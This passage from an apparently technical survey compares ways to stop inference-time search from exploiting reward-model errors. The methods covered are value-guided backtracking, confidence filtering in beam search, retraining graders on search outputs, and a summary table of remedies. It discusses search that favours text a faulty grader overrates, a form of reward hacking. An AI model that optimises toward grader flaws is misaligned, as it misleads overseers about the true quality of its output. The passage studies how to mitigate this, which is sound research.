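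If the reward of a finished text is known exactly, errors in the values of unfinished texts do not affect how the decoder's visits are divided among finished texts in the long run. Over time, the decoder crosses each branch equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the policy's probability of the longer of the two texts it connects times that text's value. Only one branch leads to each finished text, and the value there is the true reward, so the decoder visits finished texts in proportion to their probability times their true reward.

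Suppose openings A and B are equally likely, the completions of each earn an average reward of 0.5, and one more token finishes the text. The value model correctly scores A at 0.5 but overrates B at 0.9. Sampling an opening in proportion to its probability times its value picks B 64% of the time. VGB also moves to B more often, but it backtracks from B 64% of the time and from A only 50% of the time, so in the long run it visits finished texts that begin with A and B equally often.

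For a text of $H$ steps, the walk is proven to reach that balance within roughly $H^2$ moves if every value is correct to within a constant factor. The walk may then be at an unfinished text and have to start over, which brings the total to about $H^3$ moves, or a million for 100 steps, before counting constants. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues save time by stopping at the first finished text. They acknowledge that this can bias the output. In the example, it reduces B's share only from 64% to 56%.

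They also prove a result for value models that are accurate on average but not everywhere, without assuming exact final rewards. In this case, the number of moves grows with $H^5$, and the guarantee is weaker. It ensures only that most responses typical of the target distribution keep a reasonable chance of appearing, so a further step such as best-of-n has to pick among them.

The tests used small tasks, including strings of 32 matched brackets and test cases for a simple Python function. On the Python task, all the compared outputs were valid, but the lengths of VGB's outputs followed the correct distribution more closely. The error in that distribution fell from 92 to 70, a difference of about two standard errors. VGB generally needed more computation than the simpler decoders. The results are good evidence that backtracking can correct a value model's errors. But if the final reward comes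 from a faulty reward model, VGB will still sample text that the reward model overrates.

### Filtering out improbable tokens

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a beam search that ranks partial texts by the policy's own probabilities and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished texts. The decoder has no direct access to these probabilities, so it estimates them by drawing $N$ next tokens from each partial text and counting how often each token appears.

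Estimating a token's probability by counting how often it is drawn overrates the rare tokens that happen to turn up. If a token with a probability of one in a million turns up once in 100 draws, its estimated probability is 1%, ten thousand times too high. There are many rare tokens, so some will turn up, and texts that contain them can push the right text out of the beam. Confidence filtering drops every token whose estimated probability is below a threshold. In the worst case that He, Cheng and colleagues construct, the number of draws that ordinary beam search needs grows with the square of $1/p$, where $p$ is the lowest probability of a right token. With the filter, it grows almost in proportion to $1/p$.

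The proof assumes that the right response has a higher log probability than every other response at every length, by an average of at least $\kappa$ per token. This is a very strong condition. If another response differs from the right one only in token $t$, all the earlier terms cancel, so the right token has to be at least $e^{\kappa t}$ times as probable as any alternative. With $\kappa = 0.1$, that is a factor of 20 by the 30th token. Under this assumption, greedy decoding would find the right response without any search or grader. In the earlier experiments, probability-guided beam search did worse than a simple vote, which suggests that the assumption often fails on real problems.

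Filtering also leaves the reward model's errors in place. The bound on lost reward includes the term

$$2\sqrt{\bar{C}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is one over the policy's probability of writing the whole right response. Neither more draws nor a wider beam reduces it. The simulations use a grader error $\varepsilon^2$ of 0.01, and one of them has the policy take each step correctly 80% of the time. With those values, the term exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, from 15 steps onwards, and the bound no longer says anything.

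In the main experiments, which use a simulated language model, filtering out tokens that the model rarely produces helped most when correct responses were rare. Its advantage over ordinary beam search shrank on easier problems. The oracle version of the filter sets its threshold from the true probability of the correct token, while a practical version drops tokens that appear less than 30% as often as the most common one. Such a filter could keep a search away from the strange text on which graders tend to be least reliable, but it also discards good continuations that the policy rarely writes.

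### Retraining on what the search finds

The most direct fix is to collect the texts the search selects, have people or a program assess them, and add them to the grader's training data. A few hundred of these texts can reveal grader errors that random samples would almost never expose.

Whether repeated rounds of retraining converge depends on the strength of the search. Suppose a grader has three bugs, which affect one response in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Best-of-1,000 finds the most common bug on 63% of prompts. Once retraining fixes it, the next bug appears on about 10% of prompts. Once that is fixed too, the last bug appears on only 1%, which is too rare to matter at this $n$. If the developer raises $n$ to 100,000, the last bug appears on 63% of prompts and the grader needs more retraining. The example also assumes that repairs create no new bugs, which isn't guaranteed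 because retraining changes the whole network.

The experiments with repeated rounds of retraining used value models, for which the reward model can supply new labels automatically. IVO retrains its value model on guided responses, and its gains had nearly levelled off by the third round. These gains were measured with the reward model's own scores, so they are evidence that the value model's errors shrink, but not that the reward model's do.

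Each round of retraining a reward model needs fresh human judgements, and people may miss the same flaws every time. Yu, Wu and Block doubt that retraining can ever be complete, arguing that developers can collect representative examples of high-quality responses fairly easily but can't list every way of fooling a grader. It is probably best to retrain against errors that a particular search finds often and limit search strength to deal with the rest.

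### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Information needed | Extra computation | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned $n$ or $\mu$ (HedgeTune) | True scores for a sample of responses | None after tuning; a smaller $n$ saves some | Stopped at the peak of a learned gold score |
| Soft best-of-n | The same, to set $\lambda$ | Little beyond drawing the $n$ samples | About 10% more true reward than best-of-n at equal $n$, in a constructed test |
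| Pessimistic selection | A good value of $\beta$ | A large pool, for the guarantee | Avoided a 5.6% loss on GSM8K with a weak grader; little difference with strong ones |
| Caution | Prompts and samples from the policy | About one more grading per response | 81.1% against 71.5% on GSM8K at 512 samples |
| Ensemble | Graders with different errors | One grading per member | Large reductions in overoptimisation, but shared errors remained |
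| Stochastic selection | Nothing new | None per search | Selection accuracy up by 1.6 to 11.8 points |
| Backtracking | A value model, and exact final rewards for the stronger guarantee | Moves grow with at least the square of the length | A proof, and tests on small tasks |
| Confidence filtering | Estimated token probabilities | Many draws per token if the probabilities are hidden | A proof under a strong assumption, and simulations |
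| Retraining on search results | New labels for the selected texts | Another round of search and training | Value-model gains levelled off within a few rounds |
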